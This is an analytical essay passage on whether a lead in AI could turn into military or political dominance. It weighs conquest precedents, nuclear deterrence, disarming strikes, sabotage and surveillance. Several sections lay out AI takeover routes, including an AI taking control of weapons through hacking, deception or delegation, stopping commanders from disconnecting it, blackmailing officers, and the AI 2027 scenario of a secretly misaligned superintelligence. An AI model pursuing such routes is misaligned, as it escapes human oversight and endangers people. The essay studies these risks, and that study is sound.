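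The Tlaxcaltecs saw themselves as using the Spanish to destroy an old enemy. Carballo explains that Mesoamerican empires usually taxed the cities they defeated and left local politics alone, so the allies had no reason to expect direct Spanish rule. They did keep some autonomy for the rest of the sixteenth century, partly by presenting themselves to the Spanish king as loyal from the start. People who used a powerful AI against their rivals could make the same mistake by expecting it to behave afterwards like the allies they already knew.

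Historians disagree with Kokotajlo about the role of diplomatic skill. According to ICT, Restall considers it a myth that Cortés won through superior communication and cunning, because the Aztecs were accomplished diplomats themselves. He attributes their defeat to disease, local political rivalries and Spanish steel. Kokotajlo answers that if the conquerors had no advantage in cunning, his conclusion is even stronger, since a small force succeeded with less. This doesn't follow if they succeeded because the people they attacked were divided. The same force could then win in one place and fail in another, so its success would be weak evidence of how large an advantage a newcomer needs.

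Disease may also explain part of these conquests. Smallpox spread through Mexico during the war, and a plague was devastating the Inca empire when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached central Mexico only after Cortés was far into his conquest, that it killed his allies as well as his enemies, and that disease played no part in Afonso's success. These are good reasons to doubt that disease alone decided the fighting. But an epidemic can weaken a government out of proportion to the number of deaths, because it kills commanders and heirs and breaks up the chain of command. Kokotajlo also acknowledges that later epidemics reduced local populations so much that they couldn't compete with incoming settlers. Disease may therefore have done more to make European rule last than to win the first battles.

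Hall of Maat notes that the case for technology as the main cause looks stronger if "technology" includes ships and navigation, which indirectly brought the diseases too. Armour and guns gave the Spanish less of an advantage than one might expect. In his talk, Kokotajlo said that their guns took two minutes to reload, so they fought mostly with swords, and that many swapped their metal armour for the Aztecs' cloth armour. The ability to cross an ocean may have been more important, because it let the Spanish reach Mexico whenever they liked while the Aztecs could not threaten Spain.

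Conquest also left the Spanish with a country they barely knew how to run. A participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk pointed out that the Spanish at first spoke none of the languages, worked through local elites and took over existing systems of tribute and forced labour. More direct control took a very long time. A takeover would be harder where no such systems existed, but most modern states have tax offices, police forces and payment systems that a new ruler could take over.

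The three cases are good evidence that a newcomer can win without being stronger than everyone else combined if it can find allies, but weaker evidence that a clever newcomer can create those allies wherever it goes. An AI might find plenty of divisions to exploit today, but it could not rely on an epidemic or a civil war happening when it needed one.

### A trading company with an army

The East India Company is the closest case of commercial wealth turning into hired armies and territorial rule. English merchants founded it in 1600, and for about a century and a half it was mainly a trading business. According to the National Army Museum, the company's armies began as a few guards at its trading posts and started to grow in the 1740s, when Britain's rivalry with France spread to India.

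The Company gained control of Bengal with the help of the province's financiers. Siraj ud-Daula, the nawab, or ruler, had frightened the bankers and merchants who supported his government. The historian William Dalrymple, in a passage in Far Outliers' *Bengalis Recruit the East India Company, 1757* (2020), describes how they joined with discontented soldiers and tried to hire the Company's troops to remove him. Dalrymple finds no imperial masterplan behind this. The National Army Museum explains that the Jagat Seth banking family feared the nawab would take its fortune. The family and Robert Clive, who commanded the British force, secretly offered to make Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's commanders, the new ruler.

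At Plassey, on 23 June 1757, Clive had 3,000 infantry and eight field guns, by HistoryNet's count. The nawab had around 50,000 men and 50 guns, but Mir Jafar kept his large part of the nawab's army out of the fighting. In return for the throne, Mir Jafar paid the Company and its servants about £1.2 million, including at least £170,000 to Clive, according to Scroll.in.

The Company later won with less help from inside the enemy's army. At Buxar in 1764, about 7,000 of its soldiers, with European training and weapons, defeated nearly 40,000. The next year the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces, which Clive expected to bring in about £1.65 million a year after costs. The taxes paid for soldiers, who conquered more land to tax. According to Cartwright's *The Armies of the East India Company*, the Company's forces eventually grew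 to more than 250,000 men, the largest armed force in South and South-East Asia.

The East India Company's rise to power in India supports Bostrom's idea that money can buy military power, but much of the money came after the fighting had started. Trade gave the Company ships, a foothold and local business partners. It needed tax revenue to pay for its huge armies, and it could collect taxes only after it had won battles. The Company had also traded for 150 years without ruling any large territory. Its chance came when Bengal's government was divided and European powers were at war with each other.

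The Company also depended on the British state for its royal charter and for the regular army regiments it could hire. But Parliament could change the terms of this support. After famine in Bengal and a financial crisis, the government lent the Company £1.4 million in 1773 and began to supervise it. Parliament ended its remaining trading monopolies in 1813 and 1833. In 1857 much of the Bengal Army rebelled, and the Crown took over the Company's territories the following year.

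The East India Company ruled millions of people for about a century but remained subject to the British government. Its directors and much of its property were in London, where Parliament could act against them, just as a modern government can act against an AI company's offices and data centres. The 1857 rebellion by the sepoys, the Company's Indian soldiers, shows that hired soldiers can also turn on their employer. An army of AI systems with aims of their own could do so far more effectively.

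### Britain's industrial lead

Britain's lead in mechanised industry is a better test of what happens when a whole country outgrows its rivals. Forethought uses an eightfold rise in Britain's share of world output as a precedent for AI, but the size of the rise depends heavily on the starting date. The economic historian Angus Maddison's widely used estimates put Britain's share at about 1 per cent in 1500, 3 per cent in 1700, 5 per cent in 1820 and 9 per cent in 1870. On these figures, an eightfold rise has to begin around 1500, long before the first steam-powered factory.

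From 1700 to 1870, the ratio of British output to everyone else's rose only about threefold. The same rise for the United States would give it about half of world output, instead of Davidson's 70 per cent. Half is right at his threshold for outgrowing the rest of the world, so it is unclear from the British precedent whether a similar lead in AI would be enough.

The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that Britain's share of world manufacturing rose from about 2 per cent in 1750 to 23 per cent in 1880. Britain was able to turn some of this industrial lead into military power. In the First Opium War of 1839 to 1842, its navy used steamships to attack up China's rivers, and China had to give up Hong Kong and open ports to British trade. At its largest, after the First World War, the British Empire covered about a quarter of the world's land. But Britain had taken some of that empire,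 including Bengal, before it led in industry, and it never came close to ruling the other great powers of Europe.

Britain's lead didn't last, partly because other countries copied its technology. Britain tried to stop them by banning artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricting exports of machinery until 1843. But Samuel Slater, who had worked in an English cotton mill and memorized the design of its machines, sailed to the United States in 1789 and helped start the American textile industry. By 1913, on Bairoch's figures, Britain's share of world manufacturing had fallen to 14 per cent, while the American share had risen to 32 per cent.

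Japan's history shows that a country far behind in technology can escape conquest if it has time to copy. American steam warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s. Its new government then bought foreign machinery, hired foreign experts and built a modern army and navy, which defeated Russia in 1905. Japan had decades to catch up, whereas the Aztec capital fell two years after Cortés landed. If the leader in AI improved as fast as some forecasts suggest, its rivals would have closer to two years than decades, unless they had good AI too.

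### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had an even clearer technical lead during its nuclear monopoly, from its first test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. It still could not get its way everywhere in Europe. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the Americans and their allies responded with an airlift of food and coal.

The American monopoly on atomic weapons gave the United States limited military power. The country had only 9 bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and about 50 in mid-1948. Crews had to assemble each one by hand, and only a few dozen bombers could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. But the committee did not expect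 the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender, or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe.

American leaders also had political reasons for restraint. Voters wanted the troops home after a long war. Bombs could have destroyed Soviet cities, but governing the country would have required an enormous occupying army. In 1946 the United States proposed to put atomic energy under an international authority and eventually give up its own bombs. The Soviet Union refused, since it would have had to accept inspections while the Americans still had their bombs. Some people wanted to use the monopoly more aggressively, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control.

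The Americans also overestimated how long their lead would last. Their intelligence analysts thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953, nearly four years later than it did. A leader that expects to stay ahead has little reason to take terrible risks right away, and by the time it discovers its mistake, its rival may already be able to retaliate.

The case is evidence against the idea that inventing a decisive weapon quickly brings control. The United States invented the weapon but needed years to produce it in quantity, and it had no acceptable way to rule the people it might defeat. The case is weaker evidence about a superintelligence that could also automate production, delivery and policing. A ruthless dictator, or an AI indifferent to human deaths, also might not share American leaders' reluctance.

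### Adoption against invention

In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the country that gained the most power from a new technology was usually the one that used it most widely, even if somebody else had invented it. He concentrates on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which can improve most parts of an economy.

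*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply by Ding, identifies the three industrial revolutions as his main cases. Britain led the first because it spread machinery across many industries, helped by a large class of engineers and by institutes that held evening lectures for mechanics. In the second, Germany made famous advances in chemistry, but the United States pulled ahead by adopting machine tools and interchangeable parts throughout its factories. In the third, Japan dominated consumer electronics, but computers spread faster through the wider American economy. Ding also tested his theory statistically on a larger group of countries.

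In a podcast interview with ECIPE (2025), a European think tank, he said that his book asks how technology, if it drove Britain's rise, made Britain the leader in productivity. He does not offer this narrower account as a complete history of national power. Leading in productivity is also very different from ruling other countries, since the United States overtook Britain economically but never governed it.

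Daniel Drezner, one of the reviewers, objects that people may recognise a general-purpose technology only in retrospect and that its benefits can take decades to arrive, which makes Ding's theory hard for governments to use. Another reviewer, David Kang, thinks Japan could never have caught up with the United States because its population was much smaller. Ding replies that Japan's challenge was real, since in the early 1990s its total output reached 71 per cent of the American level and its output per person about 85 per cent.

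If Ding is right, a laboratory with the best AI would not gain much national power until factories, offices and armies had learned to use it. This suggests that the holder of a new invention will need other people's cooperation for a long time. But the delay in his cases came largely from the need to train human engineers, and a sufficiently capable AI could supply that skill. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, two of the reviewers, ask whether AI might be a special case because it replaces workers and could spread by replicating itself. If so, Ding's finding would imply that whoever could deploy AI most widely would have the advantage.

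### Limits of the historical comparison

People remember Cortés because he succeeded. Kokotajlo estimated that perhaps 6 to 12 other parties explored the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. He denies that he picked unusual successes, because Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso came from the same small region and conquered large territories within a few decades. Before he had heard of Afonso, he also predicted that he would find a third case. Pure luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the three campaigns were not independent, because the conquerors had similar ships, weapons and military traditions, and Pizarro had Cortés's example to follow.

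The other comparisons also rest on very few cases. Ding studies three industrial revolutions, there has been one nuclear monopoly, and hardly any trading companies have ruled a large country. That is too few to estimate how often a lead of a given size turns into rule. An analyst can also explain almost any outcome afterwards by pointing to a weakness in the loser.

The leaders in these cases and the people who served them were all human. A clerk or soldier could refuse an order, and a commander could be in only one place at a time. An AI that could copy itself might run a conquered country without local elites or hired soldiers. On the other hand, Cortés arrived as the servant of a distant king and asked for an audience, which Aztec rulers understood. He could offer his allies protection and a share of the plunder, and they had some reason to expect a human lord to keep such a bargain. An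 AI would have to persuade people to trust something unlike any earlier ruler, and those people could read that the Tlaxcaltecs, who allied with Cortés, became subjects of Spain.

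## Strategic studies of military superiority

The American monopoly on atomic weapons ended in 1949, and since the late 1950s a large nuclear attack by one superpower on another would probably have brought devastating retaliation. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons. Anyone who hoped to turn a lead in research into control of the world would have to disarm, defeat or intimidate every nuclear rival, and strategists disagree about whether any lead could be large enough.

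### Two levels of superiority

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage that a weapon invented by AI might bring. *Subnuclear dominance* would let a state project power widely and subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents still worked. A *strategic monopoly* would also overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the mercy of one state. The paper's examples of subnuclear weapons include a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and much better drones. For a strategic monopoly, it suggests ways to locate hidden nuclear forces, defences that stop a retaliatory strike, and a "fog of war machine" that confuses an enemy with elaborate deceptions.

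Military dominance below the nuclear level would still bring great power, since most countries have no nuclear weapons, although some can count on a nuclear-armed ally. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon points out that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He thinks the first army to use AGI well on the battlefield might make similar gains.

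Better planning could also bring sudden advantages. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), describes military traps that look attractive until someone thinks far enough ahead. If one side's AI can reliably evaluate ten successive decisions and its opponent's AI only six, the better planner can set a trap that becomes visible at the eighth decision, and the opponent will walk into it. A modest improvement in planning might have no effect for a while and then suddenly make many such traps possible.

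Fearon expects defenders to benefit more than attackers once several states have AGI. Better sensors and more accurate weapons are most dangerous to troops crossing open ground, who are usually the attackers. Cyberattacks might also discourage aggression, because a commander who can't tell whether an enemy has tampered with his systems will trust complicated plans less. But Fearon concedes that if only one side could disable the other's communications and protect its own, it might gain a large advantage for a time.

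The boundary between the two levels is less clear in practice than in theory. A cyberweapon that cut off a country's electricity, water and food supplies could kill as many people as a nuclear attack, and a nuclear-armed government might respond as if it were one. A state with only subnuclear dominance would therefore have to hold back its most destructive weapons when it confronted a nuclear power.

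### What second-strike capability protects

Nuclear weapons changed war because a state can use them against its enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. A state with second-strike capability can do so even after the enemy has attacked its nuclear forces. Fearon illustrates the effect with North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population, 7 per cent of the United States' and 2 per cent of China's. Before nuclear weapons, North Korea would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Now it can deter an invasion by itself, and the United States hasn't been able to make it give up its warheads despite having thousands more.

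According to Fearon, the bigger and more skilful side usually won wars between great powers in the past, but conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A country that is losing on the battlefield can still accept more risk, so the outcome depends heavily on which side cares more. For example, Kim Jong Un presumably cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him.

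The threat of retaliation is a serious obstacle to dominating the world through economic growth. A leader with a hundred times its rival's income, as in many of Sytsma's simulations, could build far more tanks, drones and data centres and still be unable to invade. It might get its way over a disputed island that mattered little to the rival. To overthrow the rival's government by force, it would have to remove the threat of retaliation or accept the loss of some of its own cities.

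### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

States protect their nuclear weapons partly by hiding and moving them. Submarines are hard to detect in the open ocean, and trucks can carry missiles along roads and through forests. To disarm such a state, an attacker would have to find nearly all its weapons at about the same time and destroy them before anyone could launch them.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how demanding this is. If a state has n hidden launchers and an attacker has an independent chance p of destroying each one, then

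chance of destroying all of them = pⁿ

If an attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 nuclear launchers, it will destroy all of them only about 37 per cent of the time. Increasing the chance for each launcher to 99.9 per cent raises this to about 90 per cent. A single surviving submarine could still destroy many cities. However, the chances may not be independent. A breakthrough in detection could expose every submarine at once, or all of them could survive because of an undiscovered flaw in the new sensors.

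Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI has made research on undersea sensing ten times as fast. By 2040, the field would have advanced as far as it would have in a century at the old pace. Before the last of twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first deployed, sensing would be fifty years beyond the level expected when that submarine retires. Researchers are already studying how to use AI to combine different kinds of undersea signals, and are working on materials for more sensitive magnetic detectors. But the tenfold speed-up is an assumption, and if the other side had comparable AI, it could develop quieter submarines and better decoys just as quickly.

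Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, has argued that no computer could solve the *sensor fusion* problem well enough for a disarming strike. The problem is to combine imperfect data from many sensors into one reliable picture, and defenders can make it harder by adding decoys. Results about what computers cannot solve usually concern exact answers to the hardest cases. An approximate answer might find most of the targets, but that wouldn't be enough for a disarming strike.

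Fearon also suggests responses that require no AI. A general can decide where to send forces by tossing a coin in private, and even a superintelligence could not predict the result without information about the toss. A colleague of his pointed out that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, countries could move their missile submarines into large lakes such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, out of reach of the ships and aircraft that hunt them.

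Nobody has a reliable estimate of how long an ocean-wide detection system would take to build. NATO's research organisation publishes expected timescales for military technologies, but Pruet and colleagues say AI's effect on these timescales is too uncertain to quantify. Even with a perfect design, the attacker would need large numbers of sensors and enough weapons close enough to strike what the sensors found. The attacker could test the parts separately and rehearse on its own submarines, but it could never test the whole operation against a real enemy.

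### Intercepting missiles

A state that couldn't find all its rival's weapons might try to intercept the rest in flight. Superior research could improve interceptors' sensors, guidance and speed, and automated factories could make many more of them. President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative had a similar aim in the 1980s. Hendrycks and colleagues consider such a defence a possible superweapon, but they acknowledge that an impermeable shield proved unfeasible.

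The attacker has the easier job, because a few warheads are enough to cause a catastrophe. A defence that stops 99 per cent of 300 warheads still lets three through. The attacker can also add cheap decoys, use missiles that change direction unpredictably, or avoid missiles altogether. Russia's worries about American missile defence appear to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. Fearon expects that a nearly perfect missile shield would lead states to develop other means of delivery, including smuggling.

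Production could be slow at first. The United States began deploying its present long-range interceptors in 2004 and had 44 in 2017. If the number then doubled every year, it would take more than 14 years to reach a million. A leader with a highly automated economy could shorten that time by converting other factories to make interceptors. Its rivals would see the deployment and might add missiles or decoys faster than the leader could build the shield.

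### Disrupting command

An attack on command systems would stop leaders from ordering retaliation, or stop the order from reaching the people who launch the weapons. A superintelligence might find flaws in these systems that human hackers had missed, and a software attack would need no new factories. Disruption could therefore be the quickest of the three methods to prepare.

However, its effects would probably be temporary. The weapons would still exist, so the attacker would have to destroy them or overthrow the government before communications returned. States also *air-gap* much of the equipment, keeping it physically separate from outside networks. Fearon thinks they could make this separation much stricter and protect the remaining radio links with strong encryption and random codes printed on paper. The attacker could study copies of the equipment, but it could not be certain that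 the real system worked the same way until it attacked.

People are a weaker point in this defence. An AI might blackmail or persuade the officers who control the weapons, or even a country's leaders. Fearon admits that he doesn't know what anyone could do about an AI with such powers, but adds that nuclear deterrence might then not be among the world's five biggest problems. His confidence in deterrence therefore depends on the AI being much better at engineering than at manipulating people. Bostrom lists these as separate superpowers, but a system with one might well acquire the other.

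### Aschenbrenner's case for decisive advantage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence would give the leading country a decisive military advantage. Automated researchers would produce one military breakthrough after another, and each might upset deterrence before rivals had adjusted to the last. Robot factories would multiply, and the country could eventually make millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. Aschenbrenner acknowledges many possible sources of delay but thinks none of this requires godlike technology.

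His historical example is the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with better sensors, guided weapons and stealth aircraft quickly defeated a large Iraqi army. The war shows how much a technological lead of two or three decades can matter in conventional battle. Because Iraq had no nuclear weapons, the war shows little about whether the same lead would have been enough against a nuclear-armed country.

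Aschenbrenner's case becomes more plausible if the leader combines several imperfect methods. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads. A surprise attack destroys 90 per cent of them, and missile defences then stop 90 per cent of the rest:

300 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 3 warheads reach their targets

Neither method is close to perfect, but together they reduce the retaliation a hundredfold. An American president would almost certainly still refuse to lose three cities to win, but a more ruthless ruler might accept that. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, also warns that a large lead in AI could make disarming strikes possible, and notes that military planners have long considered them.

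Fearon replies that an attacker could not know its chances well enough to risk such an attack. Thousands of steps would have to work the first time, and simulations would depend on guesses about the enemy. This is a good reason to doubt that a cautious government would attack, but a leader might wrongly trust an AI's forecast, perhaps because the AI has been right about everything else, and attack anyway.

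He also objects to arguments that grant AGI any ability the laws of physics allow. With no other limits, he argues, people can imagine endless threats and no defences, and even winning the race would make little sense because nobody could trust their own government with such powers. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) answer that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They suggest that people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. The comparison is a reason to avoid certainty, but it doesn't provide the missing evidence that a disarming strike is possible.

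Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept Aschenbrenner's claim for the sake of argument and name two conditions it would require. Military capability must leap ahead very quickly, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual improvement, and the new capability must defeat nuclear deterrence. Even in Aschenbrenner's account, the drones and interceptors would take time to manufacture, so he needs either a research breakthrough that works before mass production or rivals who do nothing during the build-up.

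### Striking before the lead matures

Rivals who believed Aschenbrenner would have a strong reason to act early. They could attack data centres, chip factories or power supplies, sabotage software, or threaten and kill researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a system of deterrence based on this danger, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Any state that made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI would expect its rivals to disable the project. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that the great powers are already in this situation. To keep deterrence stable, they recommend clear warnings about how each side would escalate, more openness about data centres, and building them away from cities.

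The decision to attack depends on what a state expects to happen if it waits. In a simplified form, with p as the chance that the rival's project will bring dominance, q as the chance that an attack would stop it, L as the loss from being dominated and C as the expected cost of attacking, an attack is worthwhile if

p × q × L > C

With p at 20 per cent, q at 50 per cent and L at 100 units, the left side is 10, so the state attacks if it expects to lose less than 10 units by doing so. If AI improves gradually and the loss is only 5 units, the left side is 0.5, and almost any risk of retaliation makes waiting better. Pruet and colleagues draw the same contrast between gradual and abrupt progress, and add that a state is less likely to strike if it believes it has time to develop a response.

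The risk of attack depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on the facts. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who contributed to the work by Sarah Kreps and colleagues, points out that leaders might attack because they wrongly think a rival is close to a decisive weapon. Kreps therefore worries about a long period in which nobody knows how close AGI is, and suggests that faster, more open development could be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it encourages companies and countries to neglect safety. Kreps's solution also requires rivals to show each other their progress, and a race gives them reasons to hide it.

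Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race to build superintelligence defeats its own purpose. If an American project is easy to spy on, China can copy it and keep up. If strict security prevents this, China has more reason to attack. The United States could escape the dilemma only if China failed to understand the importance of superintelligence, didn't know how advanced the project was, or expected to win the race itself. They doubt that any of these would stay true for long, since a huge project is difficult to hide.

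Rivals might still not attack, for several reasons. Rendall and colleagues point out that leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late. They may also doubt that a cyberattack would do enough damage, and bombing a nuclear-armed state's data centres is extremely risky. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but didn't do it. Mueller suggests that China might even be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then copy their work and use it more effectively.

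Preventive sabotage nevertheless makes Bostrom's route to dominance harder. It gives rivals a way to stop a leader they can't match, particularly if the leader needs years of visible construction. But a very fast intelligence explosion might finish before rivals had decided what to do, and sabotage that only delayed the project would have to be repeated. The leader can also make attacks less effective. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose an "AGI Rideout" strategy, in which the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win an all-out race.

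### Holding back

A state that fears an attack might prefer an agreement, provided its rival keeps to it. Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a *trust dilemma*, in which both sides would rather hold back than race, but neither wants to be the only one holding back. They use these payoffs, with the American result first:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
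| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If r is the chance that China holds back, the United States does better by holding back when

10r > 2r + (1 − r)

This is true if r is above one-ninth, or about 11 per cent. The low threshold comes from the assumption that winning the race is worth only 2, because the winner risks war, losing control of its AI and losing its democracy. If winning alone were worth 9, the United States would need at least an even chance that China would hold back. People who think a superintelligence would be safe and obedient will therefore see much less reason to cooperate.

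Katzke and Futerman hope that inspections could provide the necessary trust, since a superintelligence project would look different from ordinary commercial AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues, are more pessimistic because civilian and military AI are often almost identical, so inspectors would need access to secrets that no government wants to reveal.

### Power shifts as a cause of war

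War could also begin before anyone had a decisive weapon. Rendall and colleagues note that analysts since Thucydides have blamed wars on uneven growth, which makes a declining state fear what a rising one will do later. In an earlier paper, Fearon explained why the two states might fail to reach a deal even though war would hurt both. The rising state can promise to be generous once it is stronger, but nothing forces it to keep the promise.

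Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 points. Today each has an even chance of winning a war, which would cost it 10 points. By fighting now, the declining state expects

0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40

Suppose two states are disputing something worth 100 points, and each would lose 10 points by fighting a war over it. The declining state has a 50 per cent chance of winning now, but next year its chance will fall to 20 per cent. The rising state would then expect 70 points from a war, and would offer its rival at most 30 to avoid one. The declining state does better by fighting now, which is worth 40 points. If nuclear retaliation made each side lose 60 points in a war, fighting now would be worth −10 and waiting would be better. Secure second-strike forces reduce the temptation to start a preventive war in the same way. They don't necessarily reduce the temptation to commit sabotage, because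 a deniable cyberattack would harm the attacker far less.

AI makes such calculations particularly unreliable. Outsiders can count missiles and aircraft fairly easily, but they can't easily judge how capable an AI system is, and secret cyberattacks may already have compromised one side's weapons. Two governments could therefore both expect to win the same war. A crisis over Taiwan would be especially dangerous because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. However, Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might help states monitor agreements and make binding commitments, which would address the problem of promises.

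The danger has been called a triple risk because a state that races to build superintelligence might lose to a rival, cause a war or lose control of its own AI. A lead in research reduces only the first risk and may increase the other two.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published a broader account in August 2026. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* identifies five mechanisms through which AGI could change the power of the United States or China:

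- economic growth and productive capacity
- influence over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
- misalignment or loss of control
- later political effects

Each country could gain or lose power as AGI developed. For example, rapid growth might pay for a larger army, while mass unemployment might make the government less stable. CNAS concludes that reaching AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* similarly concludes that "wonder weapons" could greatly change war, but that powerful states would still find it hard to turn military success into the political results they wanted.

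### AI 2027

Some forecasters have tried to describe the whole path from research to military power. Kokotajlo and four co-authors published the best-known attempt, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In their scenario, OpenBrain, a fictional American company, builds AI that programs better than any human and runs hundreds of thousands of copies to improve the next system. China steals one of the models but remains behind. As AI progress speeds up, American officials wonder whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent blind and defenceless in a cyberwar, and whether AI might undermine nuclear deterrence.

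The scenario then has two endings. In "Race", the United States deploys a superintelligence that secretly has its own aims. It designs robots and factories, and the government gives it special economic zones to build them in. Competition with China justifies each further step, including new weapons. The American and Chinese AI systems later arrange a peace that serves their interests. Once there are enough robots to run the economy without people, the AI kills humanity with biological weapons. In "Slowdown", developers regain control of their AI, and a small group of officials and company leaders ends up with enormous power.

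A scenario can show whether a sequence of events fits together and which steps it depends on. In the "Race" ending of *AI 2027*, the AI becomes superintelligent well before it attacks, and needs the time in between to acquire robots that can replace human workers. Governments provide the land and permission for this, so the scenario also depends on political decisions. But the authors chose every event, and a coherent story is not evidence that the events are likely. Pruet and colleagues group *AI 2027* with *Situational Awareness* as an examination of how a small lead could become decisive.

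War games provide slightly more independent evidence, because the players make their own choices. Katzke and Futerman cite one game about a race to superintelligence in which countries that fell behind regularly started military conflicts. But the designers still decided what the technology could do, and players may take risks they wouldn't take if real cities were at stake.

### An AI that commands its own forces

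Most strategic studies assume that people control the AI. Mueller sets aside the possibility that AI could take over military forces and start wars by itself, which he considers unlikely and avoidable in the near term. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI as an independent threat. Their arguments about American and Chinese leaders may not apply to an AI with different aims and vulnerabilities.

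Unlike a government, an AI acting for itself would have to gain control of weapons through hacking, deception or delegation by their owners, even if it had stolen the plans for a missile. It would also need people or robots to supply and repair the weapons, and it would have to stop commanders from disconnecting its systems.

Delegation might be the easiest of these routes. Hendrycks and colleagues expect armed forces to rely increasingly on AI because forces without it would lose to those that have it. Commanders might eventually be unable to reverse this reliance without leaving their country defenceless, as in the gradual handover that Sotala describes. The Soviet "dead hand" system, which could help to launch a retaliatory strike if an attack had killed the leadership, is a precedent for automating even nuclear decisions.

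Nuclear deterrence would work differently against a superintelligence. Governments fear retaliation largely because they care about their cities, or at least about their own survival. A superintelligence might not care about any city, and copies of it could run in several countries, including the one it was threatening. It would still depend on power stations, chips and data centres, so the threat of destroying these might deter it until it had secure replacements.

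Fear could also push people and an AI to attack each other early, as it could with Sotala's two rival AIs. Rendall and colleagues think this might happen even if both sides would have preferred to cooperate. The AI could seek allies by offering a weaker government its own source code and help with world domination. That government might then use its army on the AI's behalf while believing it was in charge.

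## Field evidence on surveillance

Anyone who wants to keep power has to find opponents before they organise. Until recently, governments did this by paying or pressing people to watch other people. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, did so on an unusually large scale. By 1988 it had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to BStU, the German agency that kept its files. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) puts the country's population at 16 million, so there was one employee for every 176 inhabitants, and one employee or collaborator for every 57.

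The Stasi still had far too few people to watch everyone. A person is awake for about 112 hours a week, so watching one person for all of that time takes 2.8 people working 40-hour weeks. Watching all 16 million East Germans would have taken 45 million watchers. If all the Stasi's employees had done nothing else, they could have followed about 32,500 people, or 0.2 per cent of the population. The Stasi therefore had to choose its targets and rely on informers, whose reports somebody had to read, compare and file. Human watchers are also a risk to the ruler, since an informer can lie or warn the target, and an officer can leak the files.

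Software can now do much of this work. Speech recognition transcribes recorded calls, language models read and summarise the text, and facial recognition identifies people on camera. If a person says and hears 30,000 words a day, that is about 40,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At 10 cents per million tokens, a model could read a year of that person's conversations for about $1.50. Doing this for 16 million people would cost about $23 million a year. Recording and transcribing the speech would cost extra, but neither requires a person to listen to each conversation. A government can also store the records and search them later, for example to find everyone who met a particular general in the past year.

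### The price of watching everyone

Bostrom estimated the cost of worldwide monitoring in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper on technologies that could let a small group cause a catastrophe. In one scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag" that transmits encrypted sound and video. Software looks for suspicious behaviour and alerts human officers, who can question the wearer or send police. Bostrom calculated that monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world output if it cost about $140 per person per year. *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity*, a message on a futurist mailing list, repeats a summary that wrongly gives $140 as the price of each tag rather than a yearly cost.

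At $140 per person, the total for the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019 is about $1.1 trillion a year. That was roughly 0.8 per cent of world output after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries, or 1.2 per cent at market exchange rates. Bostrom thought technology might soon bring the price down to $140. The estimate also assumes that software can screen nearly all the recordings, that networks reach everyone, and that people wear the tags. Making a hostile population wear them could be the most expensive part.

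A ruler who only wanted to prevent a coup could spend much less. Monitoring 100,000 officers and officials at $140 each would cost $14 million a year. Even at a hundred times that price, the total would be $1.4 billion a year, which many governments could afford.

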